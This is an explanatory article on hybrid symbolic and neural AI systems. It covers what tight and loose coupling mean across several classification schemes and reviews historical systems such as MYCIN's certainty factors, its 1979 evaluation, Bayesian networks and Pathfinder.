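# Hybrid symbolic and numeric AI systems: tight and loose coupling, and which designs have worked

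## What do hybrid systems combine, and why?

A hybrid AI system combines a symbolic part and a numeric part that both contribute to the answer. The symbolic part manipulates discrete, explicit expressions by stated rules. It may be a set of if-then rules, an ordinary program, a search procedure or a proof checker. The numeric part computes with continuous quantities. In most current work it is a neural network, but it can also be a probability model or a numerical routine. Researchers call a hybrid neuro-symbolic when its numeric part is a neural network.

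Hybrid systems are common. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe symbolic methods as already central to the strongest current AI models, which use symbolic tools when answering and learn from the tools' results in training. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Alpöge found it with Claude, a neural language model from Anthropic. Programs with no neural network then confirmed the proof, which fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

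### Symbols, rules and inference

A symbol is a discrete token, such as the numeral 7 or the word "alarm" in a monitoring program, that stands for something. A program can copy a symbol, compare it with another or build it into a larger expression without altering it. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre (1999) observe in *Hybrid Neural Systems* that most of a symbol's interpretation comes from the designer who attached the label.

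A rule states that one thing holds whenever certain others do. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program in which a burglary sets off an alarm, and a person calls if the alarm is on and that person hears it. A fact is a rule with no conditions. Suppose the facts are that there is a burglary and that Mary hears the alarm. It follows from the first rule that the alarm is on, and then from the second that Mary calls. Each step from accepted statements to a new one is an inference, and *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a chain of such steps.

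Rules of this sort are exact. The calling rule works equally well for any name a user enters. People can also inspect it. If the program wrongly concludes that Mary calls, someone can trace the conclusion back to the incorrect fact or rule.

A solver is a program that finds an assignment satisfying stated constraints, or shows that there is none. For example, if two digits must sum to 9, a solver returns a pair such as 4 and 5, and if they must sum to 19, it reports that no pair exists. SAT solvers, which work on problems whose variables can only be true or false, handle millions of variables. Marra and colleagues point out that no human reasoner could do this.

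A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formally written proof. The Riemann proof shows what that assurance contains. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library certified that:

- the formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, is the right one;
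- all 17 million lines compile;
- the theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly that statement, a match that two independent tools confirmed;
- several separately written checkers accept the proof.

Rubinstein ran a further check with an independent program, which went through 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Machines could do nearly all of the checking, but people had to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof assistant will also certify a valid proof of the wrong statement.

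### Where rules fail

Rules give exact answers only for the cases they cover. McGarry and colleagues give the example of a rule that switches on an alarm if the temperature is above 60 and rising, or if it is above 70. The rule doesn't apply at 65 and falling, or at 58 and rising. Someone has to write more rules for these cases, and for a sensor that returns a wild value or none. The usual word for this problem is brittleness. McGarry and colleagues also mention the name "mesa effect", after the flat-topped hill, because an expert system performs well on the cases its rules cover and much worse just outside them. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that exact reasoning can become computationally intractable in complex, open-ended settings.

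Raw perception is harder still. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) considers how pure logic would handle a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible images, a 78-digit number. Nobody can list the ones that show a 7, and nobody has found a short set of rules that reliably picks them out, because people write sevens with and without a crossbar, slanted, cramped or half finished.

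### Neural networks and probabilities

A neural network learns to recognize the 7 from examples. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input (here the brightness of each pixel) into an output. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The small network in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017) has 320 adjustable numbers in its first layer and 9,248 in its second, followed by more layers, and it classifies 99.61% of digits correctly.

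For each image a network of this kind computes ten scores, one per digit. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores *s* into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

Suppose an ambiguous stroke scores 2.00 as a 1 and 1.15 as a 7, and every other digit scores far lower. Since e<sup>2.00</sup> is about 7.39 and e<sup>1.15</sup> is about 3.16, the digit 1 gets a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.16), or 0.70, and the digit 7 gets 0.30. These probabilities form a probability distribution over the possible outputs, which means that each output has a number between 0 and 1 and the numbers add up to 1.

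Training sets the weights. Every training image comes with its correct label, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from that label. The usual loss for this task is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the label is 7 and the network gave 7 a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20; had it given 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. The gradient of the loss consists of one slope per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of images, many thousands of times:

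θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − λ∇L

Here θ is the weights, ∇L is the gradient and λ is the step size. The procedure follows the gradient, so every operation inside the network has to be differentiable. A rule whose result jumps from false to true has no useful gradient, although designers have several ways to handle this.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It can write by repeatedly choosing a next piece and adding it to the text.

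Neural networks do well at some tasks that rules handle badly, such as recognizing digits. A network learns to recognize a 7 from example images, so nobody has to describe one. What it learns is spread across all its weights, so a smudge or a missing corner seldom changes the result, provided the image still resembles the training images. McGarry and colleagues attribute both a network's tolerance of noise and its opacity to this spreading. No single weight means anything by itself, so there is no faulty rule to point to when the output is wrong.

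### What a network cannot promise

At 99.61% accuracy, the network misreads about 39 of 10,000 images, and its output doesn't reliably show which ones. That may be fine for sorting mail, but if the errors are independent, the network has about a 68% chance (0.9961<sup>100</sup>) of reading every digit correctly in a ledger with a hundred handwritten digits.

More training lowers a model's error rate but does not guarantee that the model will follow a rule. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging a model to comply with a rule from enforcing the rule. A penalty during training only encourages compliance. It allows trade-offs against other aims and does not determine what the model will do with the next input. A trained network can sometimes be verified afterwards, but according to Chiatti and colleagues, the methods often rely on simplified assumptions or need a great deal of computation.

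Networks also tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to add two handwritten numbers shown one above the other in an image. On new images with as many digits as the training images, it was right 80% of the time. On two sets of images with more digits, its accuracy was 2.5% and 1.4%. With a different underlying model, accuracy fell less, from 93% to 38% and 13%. The rules of addition are the same for long numbers as for short ones, so these networks had not learned to add.

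Researchers disagree about how fundamental these limits are. Belle and Marcus, who argue for hybrids, call the limitations of purely neural models "perhaps fundamentally irreparable". Chiatti and colleagues also favor hybrids, but grant that language models show an informal kind of reasoning when they write out intermediate steps, without a separate symbolic component. In 1999, McGarry and colleagues held that neural and symbolic techniques can each in principle perform any task the other can, though perhaps not efficiently. If that is right, the case for combining them is practical and depends on the resources each approach needs and how often it fails, both of which can change as networks improve.

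### Two handwritten digits and their sum

Manhaeve and colleagues made a small task a standard test for hybrids. A system sees two images, each with one handwritten digit, and must give the sum. A neural network recognizes the digits, and the symbolic part needs only one rule: if the first image shows the number X and the second shows Y, then the answer is X + Y. They trained the network from the sums alone, without labels for the single digits.

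Say that the network's output for the two images is as follows, and that the true sum is 9.

| Image | Likeliest digit | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (probability 0.7) | 7 (probability 0.3) |
| B | 2 (probability 0.8) | 8 (probability 0.2) |

The simplest hybrid is a pipeline. It keeps only the most likely digit for each image and passes the two digits to an adder. Given 1 and 2, the adder returns 3.

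That answer is wrong because the network misread one of the digits, although the adder summed 1 and 2 correctly. The only pairs in the table that give 9 are 7 and 2, or 1 and 8. The network's output did include the correct digit, at a lower probability, but the pipeline discarded it before the addition. If the two readings are independent, the network's own figures give a probability of only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 that both are right. The pipeline discards these probabilities too, so it outputs 3 with no indication of the uncertainty.

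Chen and colleagues built a full-sized version of this pipeline. A vision-language model reads two numbers, for instance 640 and 280, and a logical circuit that encodes the rules of addition returns their sum, 920. On shorter numbers, the model read both correctly in 54.49% of cases, and the pipeline gave the right sum in 54.62%, slightly more because some misreadings happen to leave the sum unchanged. The circuit was right every time when the researchers gave it the true digits, so all the pipeline's errors came from misreading. On longer numbers, the pipeline's accuracy stayed between 52% and 58%, while the accuracy of the network that had learned to give sums directly collapsed. That network did better on the shorter numbers, 80% to 55%, until Chen and colleagues trained the pipeline's model to read digits better, which raised the pipeline's accuracy to 86%.

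Better reading is therefore one remedy, and another is to change what passes between the parts. In *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning*, Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026) argue that once a system commits to definite symbols, later computation cannot revise a misreading or use the network's degrees of confidence, and the goal of the task cannot influence perception. Their own system plans how to restack blocks that it sees in an image, and it keeps graded values throughout. They tested one version with a fixed perception network and another in which the planning objective could adjust that network as the system worked. With clear images, both versions solved all 100 tasks. With blurred images, the fixed version solved 59 and the adjustable one solved 83, but the adjustable one took about 13 seconds per task instead of 10.

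A closer connection has drawbacks besides those seconds. Engineers can build and improve separate modules independently, which speeds development, as Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge even while they blame such pipelines for letting errors spread from one module to the next. McGarry and colleagues warn that tighter combinations are more complex and need more computation. Probabilities are also harder to pass on and check than two digits. A 0.7 is useful to a symbolic part only if it really is a probability and the receiving part treats it as one, and Marra and colleagues stress that keeping a number between 0 and 1 does not ensure this.

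Designers of hybrid systems have to decide how closely to join the symbolic and numeric parts. In a loosely coupled system, each part gives the other a finished result, while in a tightly coupled system the parts exchange graded values and learning signals as they work.

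## What makes a coupling tight or loose?

Researchers have used "tight" and "loose" for several properties of a hybrid system, and a system can be tight in one sense and loose in another. Finding out whether tight coupling works better therefore requires defining it first. *Advancing Symbolic Integration in Large Language Models* (Rani, Mishra and Thakker, 2025), a review of 177 studies, gives two different labels to a system in which a language model translates a problem into logical formulas and a symbolic part deduces the answer from them. The text describes the design as tightly integrated, while the summary table lists it as moderately coupled. The same table lists a very similar design, in which a language model writes equations for an algebra solver, as decoupled.

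### How much one part knows about the other

In August 1985, researchers met in Seattle to discuss how to join numerical programs to expert systems, which apply if-then rules supplied by human specialists. Many expert systems already did some arithmetic, so the participants wanted a definition of "coupled system" that would not cover all of them. *Coupling Symbolic and Numeric Computing in Knowledge-Based Systems* (Kitzmiller and Kowalik, 1987) reports that they required a coupled system to have some knowledge of its numeric routines and to reason about when to use them or what their results mean.

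This definition excludes MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s. For each conclusion, MYCIN computes a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion. But its rules contain no information about the formula that produces the number, and MYCIN never has to decide whether to use it. If MYCIN had several such formulas and used rules to pick one, Kitzmiller and Kowalik would count it as coupled.

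Kitzmiller and Kowalik then distinguish shallow from deep coupling. In a shallow system, the symbolic part treats each numeric routine as a black box. It might run an equation-solving routine, check whether the error is shrinking, and switch to another routine if it isn't. A deep system has an explicit description of each routine, including its purpose, inputs, side effects and limitations, so it can rule out an unsuitable routine before running it. They expected deep systems to be more robust and easier to extend, but slower to build. Few deep systems were fully operational by 1987, so nobody could confirm this. They thought shallow coupling would be enough for a system with only two to four routines, or with routines that the designers knew little about.

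The 1985 definition seems to require the symbolic part to be in charge. Kitzmiller and Kowalik also allowed for the reverse, where a numeric routine calls an expert system to get the value of a variable. But they believed that a purely numeric algorithm could make such calls only where its fixed procedure required them, and could not reason about whether a call was worthwhile. Language models have made this assumption doubtful, since they can choose whether to call a solver, which one to call and what to do with the result.

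### Files, shared memory and function calls

Medsker (1994) classified hybrids by the channel between the parts. As McGarry and colleagues describe that scheme, the parts of a loosely coupled system communicate through shared files, while those of tightly coupled and fully integrated systems use shared memory. McGarry and colleagues proposed three classes of their own, which roughly match Medsker's:

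- **Passive coupling.** One part finishes its computation and writes all its results to a file, and the other part reads the file. Information normally flows one way.
- **Active coupling.** Both parts read and write the same data structures in memory. Each can send feedback that changes what the other does next, so the designer has to keep them synchronized.
- **Interleaved coupling.** The parts call each other as functions, often and in small steps. From the outside, nobody can tell which modules are neural and which are symbolic.

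How the components communicate is a poor guide to the other aspects of their coupling. According to Kitzmiller and Kowalik, the typical shallow system at the 1985 workshop communicated through a global memory, which makes it tightly coupled by Medsker's standard.

McGarry and colleagues run into a similar problem with their own example of passive coupling, a program that diagnoses faulty bearings in motors and fans from vibration readings. Its modules communicate by function calls, which should make it interleaved. They class it as passive because each module must finish before the next one starts and nothing flows back. That is a sensible reason, but it depends on the timing and direction of the exchange rather than the channel.

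The channel also doesn't determine how much information gets through. In a typical passive system, as McGarry and colleagues describe it, the network saves the activations of its output units to a file. These activations are graded values, so a rule base that reads them gets as much information about the network's uncertainty as one that shares memory with the network.

### Separate parts, converted parts and fused parts

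The distinction between tight and loose coupling assumes a system has two parts with a boundary between them. McGarry and colleagues call such systems modular, and in 1999 the vast majority of hybrids were modular. They also describe transformational systems, which convert rules into a network or a network into rules. KBANN, for instance, turns approximately correct rules into a neural network, then trains the network on examples to improve it. In a unified system, a neural network does all the processing, including work that rules would normally do.

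Schmid (2026), in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, revises this scheme and drops the modular class. Schmid's reason is that nearly every complex AI system now consists of interacting modules, so modularity no longer marks out a special kind of hybrid. The revised scheme also covers learning methods other than neural networks, and it divides the two remaining classes further:

| Class | Subclass | What happens | Example |
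|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Integrative | One technique becomes an inseparable part of another | Logical Neural Networks |
| Unified | Fuzzy-based | Rules work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 | ANFIS |
| Unified | Embedding-based | Facts enter a model as vectors, or lists of numbers | KnowBERT |
| Transformational | Unidirectional | Conversion goes one way, such as from a network to a decision tree | TREPAN |
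| Transformational | Bidirectional | Conversion goes both ways | KBANN |

Schmid is right that modules are everywhere, but how closely to couple two parts is only a question when a system has two parts. The revised scheme therefore leaves out the systems for which coupling matters most. It also fits DeepProbLog poorly. Schmid lists this system, which Manhaeve and colleagues built and which learns to recognize digits from their sums, as bidirectional and transformational. But DeepProbLog does not convert its network into rules or its rules into a network. The network recognizes the digits in the images, the logic program reasons about the results, and both are still present when the system answers.

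### Kautz's six types

The best-known classification comes from a 2020 lecture by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. Its notation shows how the symbolic and numeric parts fit together. For example, square brackets mean that one part runs inside the other.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go into a network and symbols come out | A language model without tools |
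| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, a Go program whose search consults neural networks |
| 3. Neuro \| Symbolic | A network and a symbolic part work side by side | NS-VQA, which answers questions about images |
| 4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic knowledge shapes a network's training | A-NESI, in which networks learn to approximate exact inference |
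| 5. Neuro<sub>Symbolic</sub> | Rules become part of the network itself | Logic Tensor Networks, which turn formulas into differentiable functions |
| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic reasoner as a subroutine | Logic-LM, on one reading |

Researchers apply the types differently. *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies*, course slides from Arizona State University, describes type 3 as a network that turns pixels into symbols for a reasoning system, which would include the simple pipeline that reads two digits and adds them. Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues, in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, reserve type 3 for systems that run in a loop, such as abductive learning. There, a network guesses the labels of some images, a logic engine corrects guesses that break its constraints, and the network trains on the corrected labels before guessing again. Rules that act only as a penalty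 in the loss function are type 4 for Fenske and colleagues but type 5 in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*.

The dispute over type 6 matters most for coupling because it means the type numbers cannot serve as a measure of tightness. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* presents the six types as a scale of increasing maturity, with type 6 as a theoretical ideal of full integration that, according to Kautz, no system had reached. Fenske and colleagues read the notation literally and count any neural system that calls a symbolic engine as type 6. That includes Logic-LM, in which a language model writes a logical formula and a solver evaluates it without using a neural network. Depending on the reading, type 6 is either the tightest coupling imaginable or one of the loosest in use. The Arizona State slides raise the further possibility that it is only a special case of type 3.

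Fenske and colleagues reduce the six types to three patterns, which differ in when and how often the parts interact. In nesting, one part calls the other and uses its output. In a co-routine, the two parts repeatedly refine a shared result. In compilation, designers translate one part into a form the other can use, such as a penalty, a set of training labels or a fixed network layer, before the system goes into use. Afterwards, only one part runs. Many real systems combine patterns.

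### Four questions to ask about any system

Classifications keep multiplying. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) lists thirteen ways to couple language models with rules alone. Chiatti and colleagues do without types and place each system on four spectra, whose initials spell RAIL:

- **Reasoning** runs from implicit pattern matching inside a network to explicit formal inference.
- **Assurances** run from a network that developers trained without any stated requirements to one whose structure guarantees that it meets them.
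- **Interfacing** runs from a network's internal vectors, which people can hardly inspect, to formal symbols with unambiguous meanings.
- **Learning** runs from fixed knowledge, through learning from data alone, to systems in which the symbolic knowledge itself changes.

Spectra suit this subject better than categories because a system can move along one spectrum without moving along the others. For instance, a language model that gains a calculator moves toward explicit reasoning even if its training stays the same. But Chiatti and colleagues offer only qualitative positions and acknowledge that the framework still needs formal definitions and metrics. Their spectra mainly describe what a system can do and what people can know about it, and don't cover how often its parts interact or which part is in control.

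Taken together, the classifications suggest four questions about coupling itself.

**What crosses the boundary?** It may be a chosen symbol, a probability distribution or a whole expression such as a formula. Fenske and colleagues point out that this choice limits which parts can work together. A digit reader that outputs a distribution does not fit an adder that expects a digit, so the designer has to build a bridge. A pipeline keeps the likeliest digit. The alternative is to run the adder on every possible pair of digits and weight each sum by the probability of the pair. Take the two images from the earlier example, where the first is a 1 (0.7) or a 7 (0.3) and the second is a 2 (0.8) or an 8 (0.2). If the readings are independent, the sums come out as follows:

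P(3) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

P(9) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

P(15) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

The most likely sum is still 3, which is wrong. But passing on the distribution gives the system a measure of its uncertainty and keeps the right answer available if other evidence turns up.

How tight a coupling is depends partly on how often the parts interact. The pipeline exchanges information once per answer, while a search program may call a network thousands of times before it makes one move.

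Which part is in control affects what can go wrong, though this is separate from how tightly the parts are coupled. A symbolic program in control calls the network at the points its programmers chose, while a language model in control may fail to call a solver when it needs one. Chiatti and colleagues describe both the model's choice of tool and its use of the results as often brittle.

**Does a learning signal return?** If the training data give the true sum as 9, the system can use this to adjust the digit reader or leave the reader unchanged. The signal may be a gradient, which requires differentiable operations all the way back to the network, or something much simpler, such as a corrected label or confirmation that a proof is valid. A symbolic part that passes on only finished results can still supply these simpler signals, so the system can learn from it even if the connection is loose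 when the system answers.

Run-time coupling is how often and how finely the symbolic and numeric parts interact while producing a single answer. Training coupling is whether the symbolic part's results change what the numeric part learns.

### Five hard cases

| System | What crosses | How often per answer | Part in control | Does a learning signal return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Certainty factors | At each step of inference | The rules | No |
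| AlphaGo | Move probabilities and position scores | Many times per move | The search | Yes, as wins and losses in practice games |
| DeepProbLog | A probability distribution | Usually once per image | The logic program | Yes, as a gradient |
| Language model calling Python | A program one way, its output the other | From never to many times | The language model | Only if developers train it on the results |
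| Network that imitates a solver | Nothing | Never | The network | Yes, as labels from the solver |

MYCIN has tight run-time coupling, because each inference has a number attached, but no training coupling. The participants in the 1985 workshop did not consider it coupled, because their test was whether the rules contained information about the arithmetic, and MYCIN's rules contained none.

AlphaGo is tight on both counts. Chiatti and colleagues call the integration in AlphaGo and its relatives tight because the neural part steers the exploration of the game or proof instead of calling an outside tool. Schmid uses AlphaGo as an example of modular design, which is compatible with tight integration because separate modules can interact constantly.

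DeepProbLog is harder to classify. Fenske and colleagues treat it as plain nesting, in which a logic program calls a network and uses the output. Its run-time coupling is about as loose as a pipeline's if we consider only how often the two parts exchange information. But the network passes its whole probability distribution to the logic program, and the network's training depends on what the logic program does with that distribution. DeepProbLog is known as a tightly coupled system mostly because of how it is trained.

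When a language model uses Python, each exchange is loosely coupled because the model sends a finished program and gets back finished output. The exchanges can still be frequent. In ReAct, a method that Chiatti and colleagues discuss, a language model repeatedly reasons in words, takes an action with a tool, reads the result and revises its approach. The model's probabilities never reach the interpreter, so it treats an uncertain guess in the code the same as a confident one.

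With language models, the symbolic part of a system can also pass rules to the numeric part as ordinary text. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a platform for business agents that turns formal definitions of an industry's concepts into sentences and adds them to the model's input, up to a default limit of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The platform also hides tools that don't belong to an agent's field. The paper groups both under input-side coupling, but hiding a tool constrains the model much more than adding a definition, which the model can ignore.

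The network that imitates a solver is coupled to it during training but not at run time. The solver produces answers to many problems, the network learns from those answers, and the developers then remove the solver. Fenske and colleagues call this compilation to data. The network can handle new problems without running the solver, but if the rules change, the developers must generate new answers and train it again. The Arizona State slides question whether such a network should count as neuro-symbolic. If a hybrid is a system in which both parts contribute to the answer, the finished network is not one, because it answers without the solver. Nothing prevents it from giving an answer that breaks the solver's constraints.

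### Does a code interpreter count as a symbolic part?

A related dispute is over how much a program must do to qualify as the symbolic part of a hybrid. Belle and Marcus count language models that use code interpreters as neuro-symbolic, but they say in a footnote that it is debated whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, and they don't take a side.

For Chiatti and colleagues, the symbolic part can be any computer program. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus (2026) applies the label to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because of the ordinary code that surrounds its language model. He describes a large part of that code as one IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Fenske and colleagues restrict their framework to symbolic parts based on logic and leave procedural programs for future work,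 but they don't deny that these programs are symbolic.

The argument for including the interpreter is that Python manipulates discrete expressions exactly, by stated rules. When a language model writes a program to add two 40-digit numbers, the interpreter does the addition reliably, which the model may not do on its own.

But an interpreter does less than a solver. Suppose the task is to list every ordered pair of digits that sum to 9. A solver that can enumerate solutions needs only the constraint to find all ten pairs. An interpreter also needs the language model to write the search method. If the model's loop starts the first digit at 1 instead of 0, the interpreter will run the loop correctly and miss the pair 0 and 9. Both tools depend on a correct statement of the problem, but the interpreter also depends on a correct search method.

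The broad view may also include too much, since every neural network runs inside ordinary software and nearly all software contains conditionals. Participants in the 1985 workshop faced the same problem with arithmetic in expert systems, so they required more than the presence of both kinds of computing. A comparable requirement today would be that the program help find or check the answer. This would include a Python interpreter that computes a sum but exclude code that only displays the model's reply. Much of the code around an agent falls somewhere between these two cases.

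The definition of a hybrid affects how people interpret the success of language models. Belle and Marcus complain that developers do not always acknowledge the symbolic tools in their systems, which leads people to credit the neural network with reasoning it did not do alone. People can also give the symbolic part too much credit. If any model that can run code counts as a hybrid, then most of the strongest AI models are hybrids, but their success does not by itself show how much the symbolic part contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without the code interpreter.

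## How did the hybrids of the 1970s to 1990s fare?

The developers of the medical expert system MYCIN ran a similar test in 1979. They kept the program's rules, replaced its certainty factors with much cruder numbers, and checked whether its advice changed.

### How MYCIN combined evidence

MYCIN advised physicians on treating meningitis and blood infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. A typical rule might conclude that an organism is *Staphylococcus* if a staining test shows it is gram-positive and it grows in clumps. Such conclusions are seldom certain, and the physicians who supplied the rules used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers.

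The developers therefore gave nearly every rule a certainty factor between −1 and 1. A positive factor means that the evidence increases belief in the conclusion, and a negative one means that it decreases belief. The factor measures a change in belief, so 0.9 does not mean a probability of 90%. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them like this:

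*x* + *y* − *xy*

*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), an article from around 1990, gives an example. Two neighbors phone Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Dr. Watson likes practical jokes, so his call supports the alarm with a factor of only 0.5. Mrs. Gibbons is more reliable, and her call has a factor of 0.9. Together the calls give 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. Another rule links the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99. Factors along a chain multiply, so the support for a burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

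MYCIN at first scored a conclusion by subtracting the total evidence against it from the total evidence for it, so one opposing rule could cancel many supporting ones. For example, eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total to 0.999, and a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 would then cut the score to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything below 0.2. Around 1977, the developers began dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which in this example gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

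### How good was the advice?

In two early studies of 15 cases each, specialists approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice on blood infections. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by the developers, explains why this figure was hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer program and seemed to hold it to a different, perhaps stricter, standard. Nobody knew what rating a human expert would have received.

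Yu, Fagan and colleagues fixed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing who wrote them, or that one prescriber was a program.

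| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases (of 10) where most specialists approved | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first with 52 favorable ratings to the best faculty member's 50, but a difference that small means little with ten cases. The study better supports the conclusion that MYCIN could match specialists when everyone worked from written summaries. It did not test whether physicians would use the program or whether patients would benefit. A formal test of the program's decisions was only the fourth of nine steps in the developers' plan for bringing an expert system into general use.

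In the 1979 test of the certainty factors, William Clancey and Greg Cooper used the same ten cases and rounded the factors in MYCIN's rules to coarser and coarser scales. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases. When they allowed only 0, ±0.5 and ±1, MYCIN's list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but its recommended treatment changed in only three.

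MYCIN could work with such crude numbers because its chains of inference were short, a single rule often determined a conclusion, and one drug can work against many organisms. Its high rating is therefore better evidence that its medical rules were sound than that its formula was.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every rule as independent evidence. Suppose radio, television and newspaper reporters all say that a disaster has killed thousands of people, and each report has a factor of 0.5. Together the reports give 0.875. If all three reporters relied on the same telephone interview, their reports are worth little more than one, but the formula still gives 0.875.

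Heckerman worked out what the formula assumes. He showed that we can read a positive certainty factor as (λ − 1) / λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Watson's 0.5 then corresponds to a ratio of 2, and Mrs. Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. By Bayes' theorem, the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, which gives 20. Converting back gives 19/20, or 0.95, the same result as MYCIN's formula.

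This agreement requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With three or more competing hypotheses, evidence can hardly ever meet both conditions for all of them, and MYCIN usually had many possible organisms to consider.

The original definition of a certainty factor had another flaw. It defined the factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes or, for negative evidence, the share of existing belief. The 1986 paper *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013) shows that this makes the order of the evidence matter. Starting from a probability of 0.4, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 leads to 0.41. In the opposite order, they lead to 0.76. MYCIN's combining formula does not depend on order, so it cannot follow exactly from that definition.

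Rules also give wrong results when an effect has more than one possible cause. Suppose Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off his alarm, and then hears a radio report of one. The report makes it more likely that the alarm really sounded, so the alarm rule increases belief in a burglary. But the earthquake explains the alarm, so a burglary should now seem less likely. Adding a rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against a burglary would not fix this, because the rule would apply even if nobody had phoned about an alarm.

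MYCIN's developers knew about many of these weaknesses early on. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) formally analyzed the scheme, but Edward Shortliffe, who had created it with Bruce Buchanan, had already made several of the same points in an internal memo. Shortliffe outlined five alternatives, but the team adopted none of them, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was performing well. The developers conceded that the scheme would have been less trustworthy if MYCIN had needed to name one best diagnosis instead of a group of likely ones.

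### Bayesian networks and Pathfinder

A Bayesian network, or belief network, is a diagram that shows which variables directly affect which others. Each variable is a node, and arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The table for a burglar alarm, for instance, covers a burglary alone, an earthquake alone, both, and neither. Multiplying the right entries from all the tables gives the probability of one complete situation. Adding up the probabilities of the situations that fit the evidence then lets us calculate any other probability.

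Heckerman supplies a full set of probabilities for Holmes's case, and they lead to these results:

| What Holmes knows | Probability that the alarm sounded | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 0.01% |
| Both neighbors have called | 17% | 0.16% |
| Both have called, and the radio reports an earthquake | 73% | 0.06% |

The two methods give nearly the same result for the phone calls. A certainty factor of 0.94 corresponds to multiplying the odds of a burglary by about 17, and the network multiplies them by 16. The methods differ on the radio report, which in the network correctly makes the alarm more likely and the burglary less likely. To get the same behavior from rules with certainty factors, someone would have to write a separate rule for every combination of observations.

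Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing diseases from lymph-node tissue, used several of these methods in turn. It covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features that a pathologist might observe. Its developers began with a method loosely based on Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability. They then switched to simple Bayes, which applies Bayes' theorem and assumes that the features are independent once the disease is known. The pathologist testing the program noticed the improvement after a few cases, without having been told about the switch.

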